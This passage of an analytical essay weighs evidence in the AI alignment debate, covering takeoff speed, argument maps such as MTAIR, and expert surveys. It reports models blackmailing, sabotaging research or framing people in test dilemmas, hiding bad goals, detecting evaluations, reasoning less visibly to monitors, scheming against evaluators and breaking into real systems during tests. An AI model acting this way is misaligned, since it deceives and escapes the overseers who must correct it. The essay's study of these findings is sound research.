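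Yudkowsky acknowledges that the guess of halfway comes from ignorance. Some evidence suggests that deception comes early. MIRI cites Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which a model that had received secret instructions in training kept them secret during evaluations and reasoned, incompetently, about when to lie to its evaluators. Early deception is bad by Yudkowsky's count, because more of the other problems then come after it. It also gives researchers more time to study deception while AIs are bad at it. MIRI worries that they will waste this time, because people who see an AI lie clumsily tend to conclude that lying AIs are nothing to worry about.

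None of this requires a discontinuity, since smooth progress also leads to a first AI that could seize power. MIRI also expects superintelligence to follow quickly once AI reaches human-level generality, which would leave little time to learn from anything in between. But someone could drop that expectation and still distrust evidence from deep learning. So MIRI's distrust looks less like a result of expecting a jump than that of the researcher who thought about breakthroughs.

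A participant in the online discussion also distinguished three arguments that people make from the good behaviour of present models. The first is only that these models are little evidence either way, so pessimists can't say events have proved them right. The second is that future models will probably resemble present ones, so the risk is low. The third is that a particular theory predicted serious misbehaviour by now and was wrong, as a theory that AIs simply end up with random goals would be. The participant accepts the first argument, rejects the second when people apply it to superintelligence, and thinks the third depends on which theory is meant.

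This participant talks about the "alignment is hard" crowd as a group they don't belong to. So someone can refuse to extrapolate from Claude to superintelligence without being a pessimist. This fits the arithmetic above, in which distrusting the evidence doesn't favor pessimism or optimism unless there is some other reason for alarm.

People can also accept the good news about current models without becoming optimists. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, late 2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, described most current language models as pretty well aligned. He thought he would probably choose the values Claude 3 Opus would arrive at after ideal reflection over those of a median human, though it would be close. He remained very worried about future models because he disputes how far the observations about current models apply to them, not the observations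 themselves.

### Three findings from 2026

If people disagree mainly about how far to extrapolate from the evidence, seeing the same new result should leave them about as far apart as before. Three results from 2026 illustrate this.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied whether alignment training carries over to situations unlike those it covered. Their main test put older Claude models in fictional dilemmas where they could reach a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did one of these things 22% of the time. The researchers then gave it various kinds of extra training, the amount of which is measured in tokens, or fragments of words.

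| Extra training | Amount | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test in which Claude behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Near-copies in which Claude also reasons about its ethics | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Conversations advising users who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | 1% |

The result in the last row is surprising because in those conversations the user has the dilemma and Claude only gives advice, whereas in the test Claude has to act alone, using software tools. This training still did as well as 28 times as much training on near-copies of the test. It also gave the best overall result on a separate automated audit, while training on the near-copies hardly helped outside the test. The quality of the reasoning seems to have mattered a great deal. When the researchers left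 out a final step, in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's statement of its values, misbehaviour went back up to 19%.

They also trained models on documents about those values and on fictional stories of AIs behaving well, none of which were aimed at the test. In one experiment this cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the improvements from this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. They attribute the original failure to the fact that nearly all of Claude's safety training had been ordinary chat, so when Claude acted alone, its behavior reflected the text about AIs in its earlier training, much of which was science fiction.

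An optimist reads this as alignment working like other engineering, since researchers found a failure, worked out the cause, and fixed it in a way that carried over to new situations, and Anthropic has used the methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. A pessimist will point out that training on near-copies of the test produced good test scores but left most of the misbehaviour in other situations unchanged, which is what MIRI means by changing the surface.

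Neither side has to change its view much, because the experiment showed good behaviour carrying over to new situations, while the dispute is about whether it will carry over to much more capable models. Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence on how their methods scale, and that models can't yet do catastrophic harm through failures like blackmail. Hubinger is among the contributors, and the result leaves his worry unchanged. Still, it should count as some evidence against the prediction that alignment training would never change behaviour beyond its training examples.

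Seven months later, another team at the same company sounded less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. (Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside neural networks.) This is consistent with *Teaching Claude Why*, where one kind of training generalised and another mostly didn't. Together, they suggest that good generalisation is possible but that developers can't count on it.

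Pessimists can quote Lindsey as support, but poor generalisation is an observation about present networks. Someone who thinks we can learn little about superintelligence from present networks can't rely heavily on it. They can still use it to make the more modest point that developers struggle even with the easy version of the problem.

The third finding comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and less because of alignment training or safeguards. They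 judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

It matters a great deal which of these reasons explains the low risk. In a hypothetical example, a model has a 20% chance of being badly misaligned, and a misaligned model of that ability has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the risk is 0.2%. If later models are just as likely to be misaligned, but a misaligned one has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk is 10%. Extrapolating from the 0.2% figure alone would greatly underestimate that later risk.

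So the review undercuts the inference that alignment has succeeded because there has been no catastrophe, but it isn't evidence that the models are misaligned. A gradualist can add that if capabilities rise smoothly, evaluators can repeat the exercise for each new model and see the results become less reassuring. This may already be happening. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more non-public data, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

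### Do pessimists choose their evidence?

Yudkowsky trusts some evidence from deep learning. He has cited DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero and OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 as signs that large gains in capability come easily. MIRI also cites AlphaGo Zero, which started with no knowledge of Go and, without seeing any human games, became far better than any human in three days. Yudkowsky gives much less weight to well-behaved models. A critic could fairly complain that he treats neural networks as a guide to the future only when they are alarming.

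The obvious reply is that goals are harder to measure than capability, because a model can pass an honesty test by pretending to be honest, whereas no program can win at Go by pretending to play well. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, recalls something close to this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's misalignment tests, as if the company had solved alignment, but the model had realised when it was being tested, which it could do far better than earlier models. Kutasov and colleagues report that Anthropic had also trained Sonnet 4.5 on near-copies of the blackmail test, and that the model misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. The perfect score therefore had at least two explanations that had little to do with good values.

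Concealment is also getting easier. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. An AI can also hide abilities by doing badly on purpose, but this makes its measured capability too low, which is not reassuring.

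This reply doesn't account for all the ways pessimists use the evidence. MIRI cites *Sleeper Agents*, Sydney, and tests in which OpenAI's o1-preview schemed against its evaluators, which are all observations about alignment. If goals are hidden, pessimists need to explain why these observations count. A defender can answer that failures are more informative than successes, because a misaligned AI has a reason to fake good behaviour, while an aligned one has no reason to fake bad behaviour.

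The answer is partly right. Suppose an aligned model passes a given test 95% of the time, and a model hiding bad goals passes it 90% of the time. Someone who starts out at 50% should raise their probability of hidden bad goals to 67% after a failure, and lower it to just under 49% after a pass. So it is reasonable to react strongly to a failure and barely at all to a pass. But the small updates still have to be made, and twenty passes on independent tests should bring the probability down to about 25%. If a model recognises every test, the tests aren't independent, and the twentieth pass adds almost nothing to the first.

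The defence is weakest on takeoff. Smooth trends in language model performance are evidence about capability, which is supposedly the trustworthy kind. Someone who accepts AlphaGo Zero as evidence because nobody can fake a win should also accept these trends. Yudkowsky can reply, as he did to Christiano, that he expects steady growth right up until the takeoff, so he learns nothing from the trends. But a gradualist can discount AlphaGo Zero in much the same way. Go has fixed rules, an automatic score and unlimited practice games, so fast learning there is unsurprising even if general AI arrives slowly.

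How sudden progress looks also depends on the measure. MIRI notes that in about a year, Go programs went from never having beaten a human professional in a match to never losing a match to the best. But professionals are only the top of the human range, and according to one of Byrnes's critics, Go programs took years to cross the whole range. Hidden goals therefore explain why a pessimist might discount good behaviour, but not why AlphaGo Zero should count for more than the trends.

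Optimists can also be selective, as recent security incidents show. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as bad.

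We can infer little from four cases in 481 million transcripts about what models do when they have the opportunity to do something similar, because most of those transcripts gave them none. The misconfigured test is a plausible explanation for the incidents, since the models were doing what they'd been asked to do in what they had been told was a simulation. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blames motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and says the company had described both in earlier documents about its models. An optimist who dismisses the incidents as artificial but counts good scores on equally artificial tests is making the mistake they accuse Yudkowsky of.

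### What would separate principle from selection

Better tests would help, since the pessimists' best reason for discounting good behaviour is that models may be faking it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* discusses work by Lindsey's team that altered Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to make it less aware that it was being evaluated. If models kept behaving well under tests like this, generation after generation, someone whose doubts came from concealment should become more optimistic. If they promptly found a new reason to discount the results, they would seem to be judging the evidence by whether it fit their conclusion. A pessimist could object that even an AI with nothing to hide today may change once it is able to take over. If they made that objection beforehand, it is fair and would justify a smaller change of mind, though probably still some change.

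Asking people how they would have interpreted the opposite result would also help. If the advice training in *Teaching Claude Why* had failed to carry over, many pessimists would surely have cited it, so its success has to count against their view at least a little. Similarly, the break-ins found in the 481 million transcripts should count somewhat against the view of an optimist who would have celebrated finding none. People can easily adjust their answers once they know the result, so researchers would do better to collect them before an experiment is finished.

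A survey could test whether trust in evidence from deep learning is a shared root by asking people separately how much weight they give to smooth capability trends, sudden capability gains, good behaviour by models and bad behaviour by models. If general distrust of this evidence is at work, people who discount one kind should tend to discount all four. If people instead accept only the evidence that fits their existing conclusions, pessimists will discount the smooth trends and good behaviour but accept the sudden gains and bad behaviour.

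On that test Yudkowsky looks selective, but a more charitable explanation fits the same pattern. Someone who already believes in a compact core of intelligence would see AlphaGo Zero as early evidence of it, because the system used a simple method and learned from its own play. They would see a chatbot's good manners as imitation of human text. Their trust in each piece of evidence would then follow from their view of intelligence and would not be a separate root. We could check this by comparing two believers in a core, one who expects disaster and one who doesn't. If both emphasize AlphaGo Zero and discount the smooth trends, their view of intelligence explains the selectivity. If only the pessimist does, pessimism is the more likely explanation.

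## What maps of the argument imply about causal order

To compare any two people, including two who believe in a core, we need to know which of their other beliefs matter. Researchers have twice drawn the whole debate as a diagram, with boxes for hypotheses and arrows showing which hypotheses bear on others. The argument has the shape of the direct path if every arrow from general views about intelligence to alignment difficulty goes through takeoff, and looks more like a mixture or a shared root if some arrows bypass it.

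### The 2019 diagram

Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published the first diagram in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (2019). It has one box for a discontinuous jump to AGI and another for a discontinuous jump beyond AGI. A jump to AGI would most likely come from a new algorithm, a change of architecture or a sudden increase in scale, and a jump beyond it from an AI that improves itself. They write that either jump "reduces the opportunity to correct course".

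They attribute the difficulty of alignment mostly to factors other than a jump in capabilities. One of their hypotheses, which they associate with MIRI, is that a catastrophic failure would be very hard to recognise or anticipate. They think this hypothesis depends a good deal on whether the first AGI will act like a single agent pursuing goals. Such an agent could arise without a jump, either because people build it on purpose for its efficiency or because training produces it by accident, as natural selection produced humans.

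Whether AI progress is discontinuous affects which approaches to alignment could work. Some researchers hope to build a corrigible AI, one that helps its overseers correct it, by running many experiments and fixing errors along the way. Cottier and Shah note that this approach assumes there will be no discontinuity. Others want a mathematical theory of preferences first. Someone who expects a jump has a reason to give up on the experimental approach, but so does someone who expects a smooth takeoff and thinks a goal-directed AI would get around every safeguard. The diagram also includes "creeping failure", in which small problems pile up while AI gradually gains influence, so someone could be pessimistic without expecting a jump.

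Cottier and Shah call the arrows "soft relations", and an exchange in the comments supports reading them loosely. When a reader questioned one arrow, an author replied that a few months had passed and they could no longer be certain why it was there. The reader had also suggested a different arrow, but the author thought that connection was too weak to fit the diagram's "clutter budget". A missing arrow may therefore only mean that Cottier and Shah left out a weak connection to limit clutter.

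### MTAIR's opening module

The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project, or MTAIR, set out to turn that diagram into a model that could calculate probabilities. Cottier and Sammy Martin both joined the team, which described its work in eight posts, collected as *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, and then in a summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022). The team uses "high-level machine intelligence" to mean machines that can do almost all economically relevant mental work. That is close enough to AGI that this report uses "AGI" instead.

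The model starts with analogies, from five areas:

- Human evolution, and whether intelligence rose quickly in our ancestors without much stronger selection for it.
- Machine learning, and whether systems like GPT-3 show that simple methods gain broad abilities as they grow. Hanson's counterargument is that if the field advanced in leaps, a few breakthrough papers would collect an unusually large share of the citations.
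- Human culture, where Yudkowsky sees the scientific method as a single insight that suddenly gave people far more control over nature.
- The history of AI, in which general methods that use more computing power have tended to beat hand-crafted ones.
- The brain, including the small genome, the fairly uniform cortex, and the large differences in scientific ability between people with the same basic brain design.

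There are also general priors, such as whether "general intelligence" is a coherent idea. The AI researcher François Chollet thinks all intelligence is highly specialised, which would leave little for an intelligence explosion to increase.

The module has four outputs: how hard it is to make an AI slightly more intelligent once it reaches roughly human level, whether this gets rapidly harder afterwards, whether there is a ceiling on intelligence not far above the human level, and whether progress depends mainly on the intelligence already available or on things like slow physical experiments.

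The team acknowledges that it inferred the difficulty question. Christiano and Yudkowsky argue directly from human evolution to opposite views of takeoff, and the team supposes that each relies on an unstated belief about how AI progress works. It takes this belief to be about how hard further gains are. That is a sensible guess, but it means that one of the most important boxes in the model is the team's reconstruction of what the two men think.

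### How the classifier combines the analogies

The team uses a naive Bayes classifier to turn the analogies into the two judgments about difficulty. For each piece of evidence, someone estimates a likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely the evidence would be if further gains in intelligence were easy than if they were hard. The classifier multiplies the starting odds by all the ratios.

Suppose someone starts with even odds that further gains are easy. They think a uniform cortex is twice as likely if gains are easy, and a small genome 1.5 times as likely. These numbers are invented. The result is

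1 × 2 × 1.5 = 3, or odds of 3 to 1, which is a probability of 75%.

The classifier is "naive" because it assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether gains are easy or hard. But perhaps the cortex is uniform because a small genome can't specify a complicated one. Anyone who knows the cortex is uniform would then already expect a small genome. If the genome adds no evidence, the odds should stay at 2 to 1, or 67%. If it adds a little, with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, they should be 2.2 to 1, or 69%.

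The error grows as more analogies are added. Five areas with a ratio of 1.5 each would give odds of about 7.6 to 1, or 88%. If the five contain only as much information as two independent ones, the correct odds are 2.25 to 1, or 69%. Evolution, the brain and culture all concern the same species, so they seem very likely to overlap somewhat. People who reason informally can make the same mistake, counting one fact about humans three times and becoming too sure of a sudden takeoff.

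The classifier helps sort out disagreements by separating whether a claim is true from how much evidence it provides about AI. Biologists may be able to establish whether intelligence accelerated in our ancestors, but the team is much less sure what that would imply for machines. Two people could agree on every fact about evolution, enter different likelihood ratios and reach opposite views on takeoff.

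A reader found an ambiguity in the machine learning part. Some people think the crucial insight about intelligence has already happened, so they see today's systems as evidence that gains are easy. Others think the insight is still to come and that today's systems are a dead end. The reader pointed out that both groups have reason to expect a fast takeoff. A team member mostly agreed and said that later modules would deal with the different ways gains could come. Using people's opinions of GPT-3 to measure belief in a core would put these two groups on opposite sides.

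### From easy gains to a sudden takeoff

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* argues that if gains in ability are hard to make around the human level, AGI probably needs many separate breakthroughs, each a small step. If gains are easy, it may need only a few, and the last could take AI from far below human level to human level. The team provisionally defines "few" as at most two new paradigms and nine smaller breakthroughs. A jump could also happen because the last piece makes everything else work. With a simulated human brain, for example, 99% of the work presumably wouldn't produce anything like 99% of the ability.

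The team treats an intelligence explosion separately from a discontinuity. An explosion driven by better software requires that gains not get rapidly harder to make, that there be no ceiling close to the human level, and that no slow outside process hold up progress. The separation is useful because it distinguishes well-known positions. In the team's table, Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect an explosion, but only Yudkowsky expects a discontinuity, and Hanson expects neither. The post has no matching table of their views on alignment, so it can't show which views on takeoff and alignment go together.

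### Routes to misalignment

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* is the fourth post, and the seventh, *Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence*, covers alignment failure. In the seventh post, misaligned AGI occurs only if someone builds AGI, nobody has found a way to align it beforehand, and people can't correct its course afterwards. Takeoff speed and discontinuity affect the last condition, because faster progress leaves less time to catch and fix bad behaviour. The team assumes that both matter less for methods meant to align an AI on the first try.

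Takeoff also matters much less in the model if the AI is corrigible, since people can then deal with problems as they come up. Suppose there is a 70% chance that nobody aligns AGI beforehand. Suppose also that people can always fix a corrigible AI, but fail to fix an incorrigible one 90% of the time after a jump and 40% of the time on a smooth path. If these chances are independent, multiplying them gives the following probabilities of misaligned AGI.

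| Chance that AGI is incorrigible | After a jump | On a smooth path | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 22% | 28 points |
| 20% | 13% | 6% | 7 points |

With these invented figures, the direct path is four times as strong for someone who expects AIs to resist correction as for someone who mostly doesn't, so an average across both groups would not be accurate for either.

Whether the AI is corrigible depends on other parts of the model, including the one described in *Modeling Risks from Learned Optimization*, which covers goals that match what an AI's makers want in training but not elsewhere. For example, an AI trained on mazes where every door is red, including the exit, may learn to look for red doors instead of the exit. The team estimates how likely such a mismatch is with two more naive Bayes classifiers, one for whether the AI will pursue a learned goal at all and one for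 whether that goal will be wrong. Both use present-day machine learning, companies, and humans under natural selection as evidence.

Human evolution appears twice in the map, once as evidence about how easy it is to increase intelligence and once as evidence about learned goals. The second use affects alignment difficulty without going through takeoff. No arrow connects the two uses, but how much a person trusts evolution as a guide to AI could easily determine the likelihood ratios they assign in both places. That trust would then be a common cause that the map leaves out, though the team did plan to add something close to it, a general uncertainty about whether it had chosen the right comparisons.

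The opening module also has its own way around takeoff. Its outputs influence the team's forecasts of when AGI will arrive and what type it will be, and both affect alignment. The date determines how much time safety researchers have. The type affects whether training could give the AI a wrong goal, and it also affects the chance of a jump. The main routes look like this:

- Analogies → ease of further gains → sudden or fast takeoff → less chance to correct course → misaligned AGI
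- Analogies → type of AGI → wrong learned goals → incorrigible AI → misaligned AGI
- Analogies → date of AGI → time for safety research → misaligned AGI

The first has the form of a direct path. The second makes the type of AGI a shared source, because the same box also feeds into discontinuity. MTAIR's model therefore combines the two. Someone who followed it exactly would become less pessimistic after ruling out a jump, but would keep any worries that came from the type of AGI.

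The type of AGI is a shared root in the diagram, but it can push the two beliefs in opposite directions. If the first AGI is a simulated human brain, a jump is more likely, because an almost finished simulation may not work. But nobody trained that brain towards a goal, so the problem of wrong learned goals doesn't arise in the same way. If AGI comes from current deep learning, the team expects fewer remaining breakthroughs, which in its model favours a jump, and wrong learned goals are also possible. People who expect AGI to come from deep learning would then tend to expect a sudden takeoff and be pessimistic about alignment. According to Byrnes, however, those who expect language models to become superintelligent mostly expect a smooth path.

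A sudden takeoff can also raise catastrophe estimates without making alignment any harder. It would probably leave one project far ahead of the rest, and that project may become powerful enough to overcome all opposition. Even if its AI does exactly what the people in charge want, they may want something terrible. If AGI is instead spread among many projects, the model includes other routes to disaster, such as competition that destroys most of what people value.

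Because the team's model has no loops and places misaligned AGI downstream of takeoff, misaligned AGI can't also influence takeoff. One small exception is that an incorrigible AI might be more willing to eliminate its rivals, which would leave power in fewer hands. In that case an alignment problem affects the shape of takeoff, but not whether there is a jump.

### What the team asked experts

A more basic limitation is that the arrows don't necessarily represent causes. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* states that its model "is not a causal model per se" and that arrows stand for probabilistic influence. One arrow goes from the date of AGI to the number of breakthroughs still needed, because an early date suggests that few remain. In reality, the number of breakthroughs presumably affects the date and not the reverse. Even an arrow that matched a real cause would describe what makes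 AI dangerous, whereas we are looking for what makes people think it is dangerous.

The team built the model mainly from published arguments and its own understanding, with comments from outside researchers. It planned to add experts' probabilities later. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, the eighth post, reports that the team had tested its methods for questioning experts only internally. The June 2022 summary report describes software that "can incorporate probability estimates", but this doesn't show that the team had collected any from experts.

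The planned first round was about terms rather than probabilities. The team wanted to give people cards with AI safety terms, ask them to sort the cards into groups and discuss their reasons. It first wanted to find out which terms experts understand differently, because people who mean different things by a term would be estimating the probability of different things. If many people had grouped "discontinuity" with "misalignment", their explanations would have been useful evidence of how they connect the two, but wouldn't have shown which belief came first.

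Some reasons for disagreeing don't fit in any box on an argument map. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which discusses a later attempt to quantify the argument, describes people who can find no specific flaw in a prediction but distrust it because abstract arguments with many steps are fairly often wrong. Such a person might discount both the case for a jump and the case for misalignment, however the map connects them.

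### Maps made from what people say

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used several language models to extract arguments about AI from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. These included 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. They then compared pairs of speakers and sorted each pair's disagreements into those that stand alone and those that would disappear if another disagreement were resolved.

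This distinction is close to what we need. One of their pairs is Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control superintelligence indefinitely. Both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but they disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people can recover from failures. If agreeing about speed would lead two speakers to agree about recovery, their arguments would fit the direct path. If they would still disagree, something else must explain at least part of their disagreement about recovery.

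But the language models judge this from the logic of what each speaker said, without asking either speaker to reconsider anything. They also supply missing premises, and 76% of the conclusions in the whole collection rest on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. Koçak and colleagues write that expressed reasoning "need not coincide with the private reasoning that produced an opinion". Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. That argument may have made him pessimistic, or he may have found it after he already was.

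## Surveys that ask about both takeoff and risk

Several surveys have asked the same people about both takeoff and catastrophe. Researchers need at least this to tell whether the two beliefs go together among more than a few well-known debaters. Nobody appears to have published the correlation from the largest of these surveys. One has been published from a smaller survey, but the method used ignores the difference between expecting a fast takeoff and expecting a slow one.

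### What machine learning researchers expect

AI Impacts has surveyed machine learning researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 round was the largest, with 2,778 respondents who had recently published at one of six leading venues. Its questions about takeoff, as Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe them, start from the moment when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That is a stricter standard than AGI. These were the main questions on takeoff and catastrophe:

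| Question | People who answered | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the argument for an intelligence explosion broadly correct? | 299 | 41–60% likely |
| Will technological progress become about ten times faster within 2 years of that moment? Within 30? | 298 | 20%; 80% |
| Will AI be vastly better than humans at all professions within 2 years? Within 30? | 282 | 10%; 60% |
| Will the long-run impact be extremely bad, e.g. human extinction? | 2,704 | 5% |
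| Will AI cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | 1,321 | 5% |
| Will human inability to control AI cause this? | 661 | 10% |
| Will AI cause this within 100 years? | 655 | 5% |

The intelligence explosion argument is that once AI does nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 29% of those asked about this argument thought it more than 60% likely to be right, and 47% thought it at most 40% likely. In the 2025 journal version of the survey paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues conclude that the median respondent didn't expect an intelligence explosion but thought it a serious possibility.

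All three takeoff questions are about speed, so the answers don't distinguish people who expect a discontinuity from people who expect smooth but very fast growth. Even Christiano, like Yudkowsky, might give a fairly high probability to vastly superhuman AI within two years.

The median extinction estimates are inconsistent. People asked about extinction through loss of control gave a median of 10%, while people asked about extinction from any AI advance gave 5%, even though the second question covers the first and its probability can't be lower. The same inconsistency appeared in 2022. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the wording is a more likely explanation than a difference between the groups. Many respondents probably had no settled number in mind, and answers that shift with the wording would weaken any correlation with takeoff beliefs.

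The 2023 survey also asked how hard alignment is. Respondents read a summary of computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI will do exactly what its makers ask for rather than what they want. Of the 1,274 who then compared this problem with others in AI, 57% called it harder or much harder. Researchers could also correlate these answers with the takeoff answers. This might be a better test than using catastrophe estimates, which also depend on what respondents expect from governments and companies.

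Many respondents don't seem to think faster AI progress is bad. Grace and colleagues asked 675 of them what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose something slower than the current rate and 38% something faster. Progress over five years is not the same as takeoff, but the answers suggest that expecting a fast takeoff could raise some people's catastrophe estimates and lower others'. Because these effects could cancel out, the correlation across the whole sample could be near zero even if takeoff expectations directly affected almost everyone's estimates.

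### A correlation that anyone could calculate

The takeoff and extinction answers come largely from the same people, even though most questions went to a random fraction of respondents and each person saw at most one of the three takeoff questions. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the random assignments were independent of one another, and that nearly everyone answered both the question about extremely bad outcomes and one of the three about extinction. So of the 282 people who estimated the chance of vastly superhuman AI within two years, about 275 should also have given a probability for an extremely bad outcome, and about 67 should have answered the question on loss of control.

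With 275 people, chance would rarely produce a correlation stronger than 0.12 in either direction, so even a fairly weak link should show up. With 67 people, the threshold is about 0.24. AI Impacts has released the anonymised answers, and anyone can analyse them with the open-source code from Tom Adamczewski's report, announced in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. Correlating the takeoff answers with the extinction answers would take an afternoon. The 2024 round, announced in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, offers another chance to do this.

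Someone did take a quick look at the 2022 data. In November of that year, a researcher who suspected that people answer risk questions from a general factor of doom checked three pairs of questions and saw no correlation in any of them:

- the chance of tenfold faster technological progress within two years of human-level AI, against the year by which human-level AI is 50% likely
- the chance of AI vastly smarter than humans within two years of human-level AI, against the chance of human-level AI within 20 years
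- the chance of extinction through loss of control, against the chance of human-level AI within ten years

Every comparison is between timing and either takeoff or extinction, so we can't infer from them how views on takeoff and extinction are related. Suppose 200 people expect both a sudden takeoff and extinction, and another 200 expect neither. If half of each group thinks AGI will come soon and half thinks it is far off, timing is unrelated to either view, even though the two views are perfectly correlated.

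Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which respondents collectively gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The median answers on takeoff and extinction didn't change. Among these respondents, beliefs about when AI will arrive seem fairly separate from beliefs about what happens afterwards. Because neither median changed, comparing the two surveys can't show whether expectations about extinction follow expectations about takeoff, or the reverse.

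The researcher was unsure whether the correlations were missing because respondents use several detailed models of the future or because they lack even a simple one. The second explanation is a real concern, since only about 10% of the 2023 respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. People who have barely thought about takeoff or extinction have had little reason to connect the two, so a zero correlation among them would be weak evidence about people who have argued about takeoff for years.

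AI Impacts kept its survey invitation vague and paid respondents, and 15% of the people it contacted took part. The median extinction estimate was 5% both for all respondents and for those who had given the subject little or no thought, so an excess of worried respondents can't explain that figure. Attendees surveyed at one event in February 2026 were much more worried, with a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. But that survey had only 59 usable responses, and it covered when AGI would arrive, not how suddenly.

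### The correlation of 0.96

*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) reports a correlation of 0.96 between AI's "transition" and its "technical risk". This at first appears to be very strong evidence that people who expect a sudden takeoff also expect alignment to fail.

They recruited participants from AI companies, research groups on AI risk, defence and intelligence organisations, online alignment forums and conferences on existential risk. Participants rated 47 possible conditions, such as an AI arms race or strong international governance. In all, 79 people rated how likely the conditions were, and 42 rated how large an impact each would have on society and security if it occurred. The average ratings for the four kinds of takeoff, out of 100, were:

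| Takeoff | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 20 | 33 |
| Moderate, with governments and companies competing | 50 | 55 |
| Moderate, uncontrolled | 60 | 55 |
| Fast | 88 | 45 |

Fast takeoff here means a discontinuity in which an AI of roughly human ability improves itself and becomes superintelligent in minutes, hours or days. Participants rated its impact the highest of all 47 conditions. They seem to have understood "impact" as close to harm, because they gave some of their lowest ratings to international cooperation (13) and strong corporate safety standards (12). So as a group they thought a fast takeoff would be far worse than a slow one.

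Part of the 68-point gap between fast and slow takeoffs has nothing to do with suddenness, though. In a slow takeoff, by definition, powerful AI takes decades or longer, and there may be an AI winter, when progress and funding dry up. People may have given it a low rating because not much happens in it. An uncontrolled moderate takeoff is a better comparison, since change is still too fast for society to manage but there is no sharp break. The gap between it and a fast takeoff is 28 points. Even that probably overstates how much suddenness matters, because the fast takeoff is the only one of the four scenarios that by definition ends in superintelligence.

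Participants also rated the likelihood of a fast takeoff at 45, compared with 74 for goal alignment remaining unsolved and 65 for AI seeking power. On average, this group expected serious alignment problems but not a fast takeoff.

None of these averages shows whether the same individuals gave high ratings to both fast takeoff and misalignment. The 0.96 seems to, but it compares two composite scores. Kilian and colleagues grouped the 47 conditions into 14 dimensions and gave each dimension the average of its conditions. The transition score is therefore the average of the ratings for slow, fast and both kinds of moderate takeoff. Three invented participants show what this does to the likelihood ratings:

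| Participant | Slow | Moderate, competing | Moderate, uncontrolled | Fast | Transition score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects a fast takeoff | 10 | 40 | 40 | 90 | 45 |
| Expects a slow takeoff | 90 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 45 |
| Gives everything a high rating | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

People who expect a fast takeoff get the same score as people who expect a slow one, so no correlation with that score can show that believers in a fast takeoff are more pessimistic. The score is higher for people who give high ratings in general. Someone who gives 80s to everything will also have a high average for technical risk, which combines three kinds of alignment failure, and someone who gives 30s to everything will have a low average for both.

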